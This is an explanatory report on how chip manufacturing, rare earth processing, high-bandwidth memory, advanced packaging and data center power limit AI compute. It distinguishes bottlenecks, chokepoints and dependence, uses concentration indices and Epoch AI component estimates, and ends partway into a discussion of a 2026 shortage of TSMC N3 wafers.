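# Chip Manufacturing, Rare Earths and Data Centers as Limits on AI Capability

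## The chips, materials and buildings that AI runs on

Modern AI systems learn and answer by doing enormous amounts of arithmetic, most of it on a few kinds of specialized chips called AI accelerators, or AI chips. These chips perform far more multiplications and additions at once than an ordinary processor does. Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, which are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power these chips provide. Companies use it for training, which adjusts a new model to large amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users.

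Chips and computing time account for 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. By late 2025 the top five designers had delivered about 20 million AI chips. Because these chips vary widely in power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. For example, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's list of findings, *AI chips*, counts as 2 million H100-equivalents.

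A company that wants more compute depends on a long chain of suppliers. Discussions of what might slow AI down tend to focus on chip factories, rare earths and data centers. Following one accelerator from refined materials to a paying customer shows where each is involved.

### Refined materials

An accelerator starts as silicon, which manufacturers grow in furnaces and slice into thin discs called wafers, typically 300 millimeters across. They then polish and clean the wafers, which must be extremely pure and smooth because small flaws ruin chips. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, chip factories also need specialized chemicals and gases.

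Rare earths are a separate group of 17 metals: the 15 lanthanides (the row from lanthanum to lutetium that usually sits below the main periodic table), scandium and yttrium. The name is misleading, because some of them are fairly common in the Earth's crust. The U.S. Geological Survey's web page *Rare Earths Statistics and Information* ranks cerium 25th among the crust's 78 common elements, at 60 parts per million. Thulium and lutetium, the least abundant rare earths on its list, reach about 0.5 parts per million. But Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, part of the Survey's annual summaries, notes that minable concentrations are less common than for most other mineral commodities.

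After mining, the rare earths still have to be separated, which is difficult because they occur mixed together and behave almost identically. In solution the lanthanides all have a charge of +3, and their ions shrink by just 18 percent from the first of the series to the last, according to *Developing Lanthanide-Nitrate Cluster Chemistry toward Rare Earth Separations*. Neighboring ions therefore differ in size by little more than 1 percent on average, which gives chemists very little difference to use in separating them. In 1907 Georges Urbain needed 15,000 crystallizations to isolate lutetium from ytterbium.

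Modern plants separate rare earths by solvent extraction. Operators dissolve the mixed elements in acid and bring the solution into contact with an oily liquid containing an extractant, a chemical that binds some of the elements slightly more readily than others. The two liquids do not mix, so operators can draw off the oily one, which is now slightly richer in the elements they want. Each contact changes the proportions so little that a large plant may have well over 1,500 stages. The process yields individual oxides, which refiners turn into metals and alloys. Magnet makers, the most valuable customers, press the alloy powder into permanent magnets. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Rare Earth Elements*, describes separation as the technical core of the industry. China dominates both separation and magnet making.

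The industry divides rare earths by atomic weight. The light ones include lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium, and the heavy ones include terbium, dysprosium and the elements after them, usually along with yttrium. Sources differ on which group europium and gadolinium belong to, and some list scandium separately. The distinction matters because the two groups tend to come from different deposits. Bastnaesite and monazite, the ores at the big hard-rock mines in China, California and Australia, are rich in light rare earths. Much of the heavy supply comes from ion-adsorption clays in southern China and Myanmar, where the metals are loosely attached to clay particles and miners can wash them out with a salt solution.

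Heavy rare earths are scarcer than light ones, and some are far more expensive. By Johnston's figures, a kilogram of oxide in 2025 cost $1.71 for cerium and $73 for neodymium, which are both light. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) gives $239 for dysprosium and $1,010 for terbium, which are both heavy. Ytterbium is also heavy, but its oxide cost only $15. No mine can produce only the element that buyers want. Neodymium is mined together with large amounts of cheap cerium and lanthanum, so its supply responds poorly to its own price. The IEA calls this the "basket problem."

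Gallium and germanium are not among the 17 rare earths and do not come from rare earth mines, although they are often mentioned with them. Most gallium is a byproduct of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminum. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) lists its main use as compound semiconductors, such as gallium arsenide, for certain integrated circuits, lasers and LEDs. Germanium occurs with zinc and some other metal ores and in some lignite coal. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that its largest uses in the United States are fiber optics and infrared optics. Both are easily confused with rare earths because China is the leading producer of all these materials and has restricted exports of all of them. The restrictions were separate measures, with export licensing for gallium and germanium beginning in August 2023, about 20 months before the rare earth controls of April 2025.

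### From wafer to accelerator

Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their chips, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip, and send the files to a factory, or "fab." The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has most of its fabs in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Huawei cannot use TSMC because of American export controls, so it relies on a separate and smaller Chinese supply chain.

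Every chip design targets a particular process node, meaning one generation of a manufacturer's chipmaking technology. TSMC's recent nodes include N5 and N3, also called 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer. These numbers once referred to the size of real features on a transistor, the tiny switch from which chips are built, but they now mark only a generation, according to WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology. A 2021 industry roadmap projected that a "3 nm" node would have transistor gates 48 nanometers apart and its finest wires 24 nanometers apart. *The Node Is Nonsense* describes a proposal from that roadmap's chairman to replace the names with measured distances like these. The names are still used, and they do convey some information, because a newer node from the same manufacturer fits more transistors into a given area and does more calculation per watt. A designer cannot reuse the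 finished files at another fab, because the layout follows design rules that the first fab supplied for its own process.

Inside the fab, machines build chips in layers. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it to ultraviolet light in a pattern set by a photomask (a kind of stencil), wash away part of the coating, and etch the exposed material underneath. Other steps implant substances that change how the silicon conducts, or add the metal wiring that connects the transistors. The full process takes hundreds of steps. The machines process each wafer whole, forming trillions of transistors together, so a mistake late in the process can waste all the earlier work. The yield, or share of chips that work, largely determines whether a fab makes money.

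The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and is hard to produce. In a machine from the Dutch company ASML, a generator fires droplets of molten tin at 70 meters per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporizes it into a plasma that gives off the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Its *EUV lithography systems* lists models for logic nodes from 7 down to 2 nanometers and for leading-edge memory.

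Another facility usually cuts the finished wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The die from a logic wafer does the accelerator's calculating. It can hold only a little data, so the accelerator also needs memory, and ordinary memory is too slow. Manufacturers therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which they make by stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically through the stack. The stacks sit right beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM.

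An accelerator needs both a leading node and HBM because each is of limited use without the other. The node determines how much arithmetic the chip can do for a given area and amount of power. But the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) from memory again for each new piece of text, and if they arrive too slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. The memory also has to be large enough to hold the model. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 200 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 could hold it in its 288 gigabytes of HBM, but the earlier H200 has only 141, so an operator would have to split the model across at least two chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives both chips' capacities and finds that HBM had grown to about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025.

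Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the HBM stacks. Packaging used to be little more than a protective case and some connectors. In TSMC's version for AI chips, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the die and the stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon whose short, dense wiring connects them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into so small a space. The memory companies therefore ship their stacks to TSMC, which makes the logic dies and does the final assembly for most of the world's accelerators.

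### From accelerator to data center

A packaged accelerator goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack. The racks need a building with networking equipment, cooling and backup power. The big cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own many of these buildings. They use some of the capacity themselves and rent out the rest. Other companies build on a similar scale. Epoch AI identifies SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data center in the world, and OpenAI has planned a site with Oracle that would hold 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

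The industry measures data center capacity in electric power rather than floor area. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. A thousand chips need about a megawatt, and a million need about a gigawatt, before counting cooling and other equipment. Published figures for the same site can differ because some include this overhead and others cover only the computing hardware. By late 2025, AI data centers worldwide had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares with New York State's peak electricity demand.

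The amount of compute a data center delivers depends on the efficiency of its chips as well as the megawatts it can support. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much work per watt as its A100, from 2020, so an owner who replaces old chips with new ones can get far more compute from the same electricity supply. Total electricity consumption is still rising because companies are installing chips faster than efficiency improves.

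Chips and power have to reach the same site at about the same time, because accelerators lose value quickly while they sit in storage waiting for power. Epoch AI found that for leading chips the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, so a chip that spends its first year in storage has lost about a quarter of that period. Plentiful electricity nationwide does not guarantee power at the site. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a region may lack the substations and transmission lines to deliver it, and that high-voltage lines sometimes take longer to arrange than the power plants themselves.

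Once an accelerator is installed and has power, it can train models, perhaps alongside tens of thousands of others in a run that lasts for weeks, or answer subscribers' questions. A failure at any earlier step could prevent this, though in different ways. An accelerator can't be built without a logic die, and a finished one can't be switched on if the data center has no grid connection. A shortage of a rare earth would matter only if a machine or component in the supply chain could not do without it, and only once existing stocks ran out.

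## Bottleneck, chokepoint and dependence defined

When people say that chips, rare earths or electricity limit AI, they may mean that companies cannot get enough of the input this year (a bottleneck), that a government or supplier could cut it off (a chokepoint), or only that AI cannot run without it (a dependence). Each claim needs different evidence, but writers do not always separate them. For example, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) say in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that bottlenecks and chokepoints both arise when a few organizations control a flow.

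### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the input whose supply limits output now, so that more of any other input adds nothing. The simplest model of this assumes fixed proportions, meaning that every working accelerator needs a set amount of each input and no input can replace another:

output = min(logic, memory, packaging, power)

Here "min" means the smallest of the four quantities, each expressed as the number of accelerators it could support. An analyst converts logic wafers into a number of working dies, for instance, and HBM into a number of complete sets of stacks. Nine gigawatts of power could run about nine million accelerators, not counting cooling and other equipment.

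Suppose that one year's supply of logic is enough for 10 million accelerators, memory for 8 million, packaging for 12 million and power for 9 million. (These numbers are invented.) Companies can then put 8 million accelerators to work, and memory is the bottleneck. If TSMC doubled its packaging capacity, the total would still be 8 million. A quarter more memory would be enough for 10 million accelerators, but the total would rise only to 9 million because power would become the limit. Even with more power, companies would need both more logic and more memory to go beyond 10 million.

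A calculator on a Stanford course page applies the same rule, known as Liebig's law of the minimum, to growth rates. It treats the slowest-growing input as the bottleneck and sets total supply to grow at that input's rate. This works only if all the inputs initially support the same level of output. In the example above, if memory grew by 50 percent and power by 15 percent, while logic and packaging were plentiful, output would rise from 8 million to 10.35 million, or by 29 percent, because there was spare power to use up first. Finding the current bottleneck therefore requires quantities, while growth rates help predict which input will become the bottleneck next.

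Real supply chains are less rigid than the model. The Stanford page notes that the inputs affect one another, since more chips need more energy, and that several can be partly limiting at once. Conditions also differ between regions, and between training and inference. The proportions can change too. A designer can give a chip less memory, and a data center owner can free up power by retiring old, inefficient chips. A company with HBM in storage can also build more accelerators than that year's memory production would allow. But redesigning a chip is slow, so over a few months fixed proportions are a reasonable approximation.

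High prices can indicate where the bottleneck is. In the example, one more set of memory stacks would let a company deploy another accelerator, while extra packaging would be worth nothing. Suppliers of the scarce input can therefore charge more, which is how the Stanford page explains Nvidia's high profit margins. But high prices don't prove that an input is scarce, because a company without competitors can charge them even when it has plenty to sell.

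### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step so concentrated that one firm or state could withhold it and stop what depends on it, even if nothing is in short supply. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how governments use such positions. Farrell and Newman observe that the networks that carry money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, partly because a network is more useful when others already use it. A government with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect"). They call either use of a network "weaponized interdependence."

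One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. SWIFT is a chokepoint because banks that lose access have no good alternative, but it is not a bottleneck, since there is no shortage of messages. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) lists the removal of Russian banks from SWIFT among recent American uses of financial power.

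Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs both a hub on its territory and the laws and agencies to direct the companies running it. For example, much of the world's internet traffic passed through the United States, and American agencies collected a lot of information from it. But the government lacked the institutions to make internet companies cut off other countries.

Farrell and Newman distinguish this network power from a country's reliance on another for a particular good. In discussions of chips and minerals, "chokepoint" usually covers both. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, uses the word in this broader way and proposes three tests:

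- One country, or a group of close allies, holds a dominant share of the market, typically close to 90 percent.
- Buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term.
- Withholding the product would hurt the target much more than the country that withholds it.

Medical masks failed the test of substitutes because they are fairly simple to make. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and shortages followed when China curbed exports, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. American tariffs on Canada failed the test of unequal harm. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States, but American refineries, power grids and car factories rely on Canadian supplies.

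Fishman considers Chinese rare earths a much clearer chokepoint. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the U.S. Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the U.S. neodymium supply alone would reduce U.S. GDP by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance because it includes China's lost sales but not the cost of any retaliation.

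The 90 percent guideline depends on what one counts as the market. The Strait of Hormuz carries only about 20 percent of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, but Fishman notes that there is no alternative route, so the strait is effectively a monopoly for the shipments that pass through it. When Iran closed the strait in 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, energy prices soared, although Farrell and Newman had cited oil as a market too diversified to have a single point of control.

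### Dependence

Dependence means needing an input, whether or not it is scarce or under anyone's control. Every bottleneck and every chokepoint involves dependence, but many dependences are neither. Data centers and the grids that supply them need a lot of copper, for example, but many countries mine it. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, Chile mined 23 percent of the world's copper in 2025, Congo 14 percent and Peru 12 percent. None of them could cut off the supply alone. Copper's price more than doubled between 2020 and the first half of 2026, but buyers can still get it. Refining is a little less secure, since China refines 48 percent of the world's copper.

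Electricity can be a bottleneck without being a chokepoint. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, and delays like this can limit the number of chips that companies can run. But no firm or state controls the world's electricity. If a local utility turns down a project, the developer can look for another site.

EUV machines, by contrast, would be a chokepoint but not a bottleneck in a year when ASML had machines to spare. ASML is the only seller, so a refusal to supply a chipmaker would still stop it from adding leading-edge capacity.

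A chokepoint becomes a bottleneck when whoever controls it cuts supply, so an input that is abundant today can still be the greatest danger. In the invented example, packaging was the most plentiful input, with enough capacity for 12 million accelerators. If a company with 90 percent of that capacity stopped work, the whole supply chain could produce only 1.2 million.

### Measuring concentration

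Because a chokepoint requires a dominant supplier, analysts often start by measuring concentration. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of all the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one supplier's share, written as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would have the same score, so 4,174 corresponds to about 2.4. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Clayton and colleagues point out that the index's original purpose was to measure the economic power of nations, although most economics students learn it as a measure of competition between companies.

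Akimitsu calculates or collects scores for steps throughout the AI supply chain. Data sources often lump small suppliers together, and Akimitsu leaves their combined share out of the calculation, which assumes that each is tiny. The resulting scores are therefore minimums. For a market with a 90 percent leader, the score is 10,000 × 0.9², or 8,100. If a single rival held the other 10 percent, the true score would be only slightly higher, at 8,200.

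| Step | Leading share | Suppliers counted | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (top company) | Companies | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | Companies | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | Companies | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (top company) | Companies | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | Companies | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | Companies | About 10,000 |
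| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | Countries | 6,241 |
| Rare earth processing | 90% (China) | Countries | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | Countries | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | Countries | 9,804 |
| Power | Not applicable | Not applicable | No score |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest among AI models and cloud companies and much higher among the physical inputs. This limits competition policy, because regulators in the United States can review a merger between cloud companies, but they cannot create a second maker of EUV machines or order a foreign government to share its refining industry.

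The overall pattern is convincing, although some of the scores are rough. The figure for AI models comes from one day's usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The cloud figure uses revenue to estimate computing capacity. The gallium score is based on official statistics, while the packaging and memory scores rely on market research firms.

Akimitsu also compares how concentrated mineral reserves are with how concentrated later stages of production are. For rare earths, the index is 3,394 for reserves, 5,054 for mining and 8,100 for processing. Copper, graphite and cobalt follow the same pattern. This suggests that concentration in processing comes mostly from where companies and governments built plants, so others could reduce it by building their own. Akimitsu expects that to take years.

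### What the scores leave out

Packaging and rare earth processing have the same score because each has a leader with a 90 percent share, but the leader in packaging is a company, TSMC, and the leader in rare earth processing is a country, China. A company normally wants to sell, since refusing good customers would cost it revenue. A government may accept such losses for political reasons, and it can use export licenses to restrict many companies at once. Governments can also restrict whom TSMC supplies.

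The score can change greatly depending on whether it is calculated by company or by country. If two Chinese companies split China's 90 percent equally, a count by company would give 4,050 instead of 8,100. In Akimitsu's figures for frontier models, the index was around 490 in 2025 when counted by developer and about 5,539 in 2026 when counted by country, though the 2026 figure is provisional and covers only part of the year. The developers compete with each other, but nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

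How the market is defined matters just as much. Cen and colleagues used about 13,000 public documents to map relationships between organizations in the AI industry. Their concentration index for compute and hardware is 0.054, or 540 on the 10,000-point scale, which would normally indicate a very competitive market. But the index is based on each company's share of reported business relationships, and the category includes 740 companies. A deal with a small server company counts as much as one with TSMC. They say a revenue-based index would probably be higher, and compute and hardware is still the most concentrated category they studied. Akimitsu's 8,100 for packaging covers only one production step, so the two results do not conflict.

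Clayton and colleagues argue that leverage rises disproportionately as a state approaches complete control of an input, so it does not rise in step with the index, even with the right market and unit. A state with 95 percent of an input leaves its target almost no alternative, while at 85 percent the target has meaningful options. Those shares produce minimum index scores of 9,025 and 7,225, both far above the level that regulators consider highly concentrated. Clayton and colleagues write that an alternative supplier with even 10 percent of the market can relieve much of the pressure on a medium-sized economy.

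The 10 percent figure comes from a discussion of financial services, so it may not mean that TSMC and China, with 90 percent each, have less leverage than their scores imply. A payment system can often take on new customers quickly, but a refinery or packaging line that is already full needs new equipment to do so. The buyer's size also matters. A country that uses 5 percent of the world's supply could in principle get everything it needs from the remaining suppliers, but one that uses 40 percent could not.

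Power has no score. Akimitsu lists it as "constraint, not an HHI," because the difficulty is the time needed to connect new supply, not any supplier's market share. A company waiting for a grid connection can still be held up as completely as one waiting for memory, even if dozens of utilities compete to sell it electricity.

Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who warns that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. A company may have a large share because it is more efficient than its rivals, and a national figure may not match any market in which companies compete. Akimitsu also cites research finding that concentration in the United States rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally. The same businesses could therefore look more or less competitive depending on whether researchers measure national or local markets.

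Akimitsu replies that the markets in the AI supply chain are narrow enough to avoid this problem, because each is a single step with few or no ready substitutes, so a high score reflects a real constraint. This is persuasive for EUV, which has one seller and no substitute at the leading edge. It is less certain for packaging, because a market limited to CoWoS, TSMC's own process, would make TSMC dominant almost by definition. The relevant market includes any rival process that a chip designer could switch to in time.

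The reply also doesn't fully answer the objection. Akimitsu acknowledges that a supplier with a high share may be unable to raise prices if new competitors can enter easily or if its customers are powerful. High scores show at most that a chokepoint is possible. The paper describes them as evidence of a "genuine bottleneck," but a market can score 10,000 while its only supplier has unused capacity.

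### Why a cheap input can still be dangerous

Concentration also says nothing about how much damage a supplier could do. Akimitsu separates damage through higher prices from damage through lost supply. For prices, what matters is the input's share of the product's total cost:

θ = p × x / C

Here p is the input's price, x is the amount needed for one unit of the product, and C is the total cost of that unit. When the input's price rises by 1 percent, the cost of the product rises by θ percent (∂ln C/∂ln p = θ).

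If a chip costs $1,000 to make and one input accounts for 0.1 percent of that, the input costs $1. A tenfold price increase brings the input to $10 and raises the chip's cost by 0.9 percent, to $1,009. The calculation assumes that the manufacturer keeps using the same amount of the input. If it could use less, the increase would be smaller. The formula is exact only for small changes, so for a large one it is safer to add up the costs directly, as here.

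The outcome is very different if the input disappears, because with fixed proportions a chip that needs $1 of a metal cannot be made without it. Akimitsu therefore concludes that small mineral inputs threaten AI hardware through loss of supply, not through price. The paper's main example is gallium, which makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from one country.

The conclusion does not apply to every input. HBM had reached about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, so doubling its price would raise that cost by about two-thirds. Electricity is an intermediate case. Akimitsu describes it as the largest operating cost of running a model but a small share of the total cost once hardware is included. For a company planning a new data center, getting a grid connection can matter more than the price per kilowatt-hour.

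Chipmakers can be protected in an ordinary shortage when a metal is a small share of their costs. If an accident at a refinery makes the metal ten times as expensive, they can pay the new price and outbid buyers for whom it is a major expense. A government that bans sales to chipmakers takes away that option, at least until they find another seller or a way around the ban. A political dispute over a metal could therefore be a serious problem for chipmakers even if a market shortage of it would be a minor one.

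Estimating the possible loss requires more information than a concentration score, including how much industry relies on the input and what could replace it. With its 2025 list of critical minerals, the U.S. Geological Survey began using an economic model to estimate how disruptions to foreign trade in 84 mineral commodities would affect the American economy. The results are in economic terms, so officials can compare these risks with others and with the cost of reducing them.

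## Chip output: logic wafers, memory and packaging

Companies publish few of the quantities needed to find the current bottleneck in AI chip production. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, for example, and memory companies do not report HBM sales consistently. Epoch AI's 2026 study *AI Chip Components* estimates these quantities for 2024 and 2025 from company accounts, analysts' reports and chip specifications. It covers logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM for the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon).

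### How the study counts components

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer made, works out how much of each component those chips required, and divides that amount by the world's supply.

Companies report revenue by division rather than by chip, so Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its AI chip revenue by estimated prices. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs (the B200's generation) by October 2025.

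Sales figures exclude chips that a designer made but could not sell. In April 2025, new American export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20 chips. Making them had still used wafers, memory and packaging, so Epoch AI adds them to the sales figures, along with other unsold stock at Nvidia and AMD.

The study also allows for the time between making components and selling the finished chip. It assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale, and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before. If sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, about 10/13 of the wafers for that quarter's chips were finished in the previous quarter.

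The next step converts chips into components. For logic wafers the formula is:

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Die yield is the share of dies that pass testing, and packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. Packaging yield matters because a failed package wastes the logic dies and memory inside it. Some accelerators use more than one logic die, and for these "dies per wafer" means the number of complete sets per wafer.

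Nvidia's B200 is a good example. Epoch AI describes it as having two logic dies of about 800 square millimeters each. The outer 3 millimeters of the 300-millimeter wafer are unusable, which leaves a diameter of 294. A standard approximation divides the usable area by the area of a die, then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

dies = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A) = 85 − 23 = 62

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. Sixty-two dies make 31 pairs. Epoch AI's range for die yield is 40 to 70 percent, with 60 percent the most likely value. Its range for packaging yield is 65 to 95 percent, with a midpoint of 80 percent. One million B200s would therefore need:

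1,000,000 ÷ (31 × 0.6 × 0.8) = about 67,000 wafers

That is about 15 working accelerators per wafer. The result fits Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which puts the logic in each B200 at $900 before packaging losses. A $17,000 wafer with enough good dies for 18.6 accelerators works out at $914 per accelerator. But the yields are uncertain. A million B200s would take 124,000 wafers if both yields were at the bottom of their ranges, and 49,000 if both were at the top.

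Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because the available estimates of the world market are in dollars. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, which costs $2,880 at about $15 per gigabyte. The same packaging losses raise this to $3,600, so a million B200s would need $3.6 billion of HBM. The packaging calculation depends on how many packages fit on a CoWoS wafer and how many of them work.

That leaves the world's supply, which Epoch AI estimates differently for each component:

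- **Logic:** It divides TSMC's revenue from each node by the estimated price of a wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Since TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity, the global total would be 445,000.
- **HBM:** It divides a memory company's HBM revenue by that company's market share, and checks that the quarters add up to published totals of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.
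- **CoWoS:** It takes analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. These estimates are 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025.

By these figures, the million B200s would use less than 2 percent of the 3.8 million advanced logic wafers the world made in 2025, but about 10 percent of the HBM made that year.

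### From packaging to memory

The four designers used 98 percent of the world's CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025.

By contrast, the four designers' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the last quarter, partly because new chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 3.6 times as much as the H100. Nvidia's HBM consumption nearly tripled in a year, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world market only doubled. American restrictions on HBM sales to China also left more for American buyers.

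| Component | Four designers' share of supply, 2025 | Their spending, 2024 | Their spending, 2025 | What Epoch AI counts as supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | About 10% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | Wafers sold |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | Estimated capacity |
| HBM | About 90% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | Sales in dollars |

The logic figure covers TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer families and their equivalents elsewhere. Epoch AI gives slightly different shares in other publications, about 11 percent when it introduced the data in May 2026 and about 12 percent in a separate estimate. The 12 percent estimate assumes that wafers are finished 16 weeks before the sale instead of 10, so it compares the chips with an earlier period, when TSMC was making fewer wafers. Both calculations imply that the four designers used around 400,000 wafers, so they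 differ mostly in the total number of wafers produced.

Epoch AI's annual estimates agree fairly well with outside ones. It calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips in 2025, with Epoch AI at 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan at 96,000, perhaps because JP Morgan's number includes other chips that Broadcom helps to make. The underlying chip counts can also change a lot. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after switching to figures that Amazon had disclosed.

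Estimates for single quarters are less reliable than those for whole years. For early 2025, estimated CoWoS use is so close to estimated supply that in many of the study's simulations the designers use more than existed. The 99 percent figure is best read as "nearly all."

### Why a high share is not proof of a bottleneck

Even a share close to 100 percent does not prove that a component is the bottleneck, partly because of how Epoch AI measures supply. It counts only the HBM that memory companies sold, so the four designers could have bought 97 percent of it even if a third of the production lines had been idle. For CoWoS, it estimates capacity, so a share of 84 percent could mean that some lines were idle. But the other 16 percent also includes chips from designers outside the study and any errors in the estimates.

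HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, so the largest AI chip designers would use a large share of both even in a glut.

Epoch AI's HBM figure for late 2025 includes memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet put into chips. Under the study's central assumptions, this unused memory made up about $1 billion of the quarter's $11.2 billion market, or 9 of the figure's 97 percentage points. Nvidia may have been stockpiling it because it expected HBM to stay scarce, but those stacks were not limiting production that quarter.

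A low share doesn't necessarily mean that there was HBM to spare. The four designers took only 64 percent of it in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before the American restrictions took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December.

Other evidence is therefore needed, especially on whether buyers could have obtained more. That evidence is strong for HBM in 2025. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make that year. Epoch AI reports that major customers offered to finance SK Hynix's expansion, even paying for new production lines and EUV machines, which they would have had little reason to do if they could have just ordered more.

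The evidence on packaging is more mixed. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, but industry reports describe unused stock of one version, CoWoS-S, building up in mid-2025. Supply of another version, CoWoS-L, remained tight. CoWoS-L connects dies with tiny silicon bridges, and Nvidia needs it for Blackwell. Average supply across both versions can therefore look adequate while Nvidia is short of the one it uses.

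Most advanced logic wafers went to phones, computers and other products. TSMC's lines were busy, but Epoch AI considers logic a "softer" constraint because AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new fab. A $17,000 wafer yields about 15 B200s, which sell for at least $450,000 in total at the reported price of $30,000 to $40,000 each. Even if TSMC doubled the wafer price, each B200 would cost only about $1,100 more to make, or 3 to 4 percent of its selling price.

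### The N3 shortage

Outbidding other customers is easiest when AI chips are a small part of the market, which they no longer were in 2026. The evidence for 2026 comes mainly from industry analysts and Nvidia, because the data in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still ended with 2025 as of late November.

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) describe a shift from limits on packaging and power to a shortage of silicon, both logic and memory. They name TSMC's N3 capacity as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. Their article, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, appeared in March 2026 in the newsletter of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the chip industry.

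All the main accelerator families were moving to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia was replacing Blackwell, which uses a process from the N5 family, with Rubin, which uses N3. Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3, AMD's MI350X and parts of AMD's MI400 also use N3. So do other AI chips, including Nvidia's Vera processor, which works alongside Rubin, and several of the networking chips that connect accelerators.

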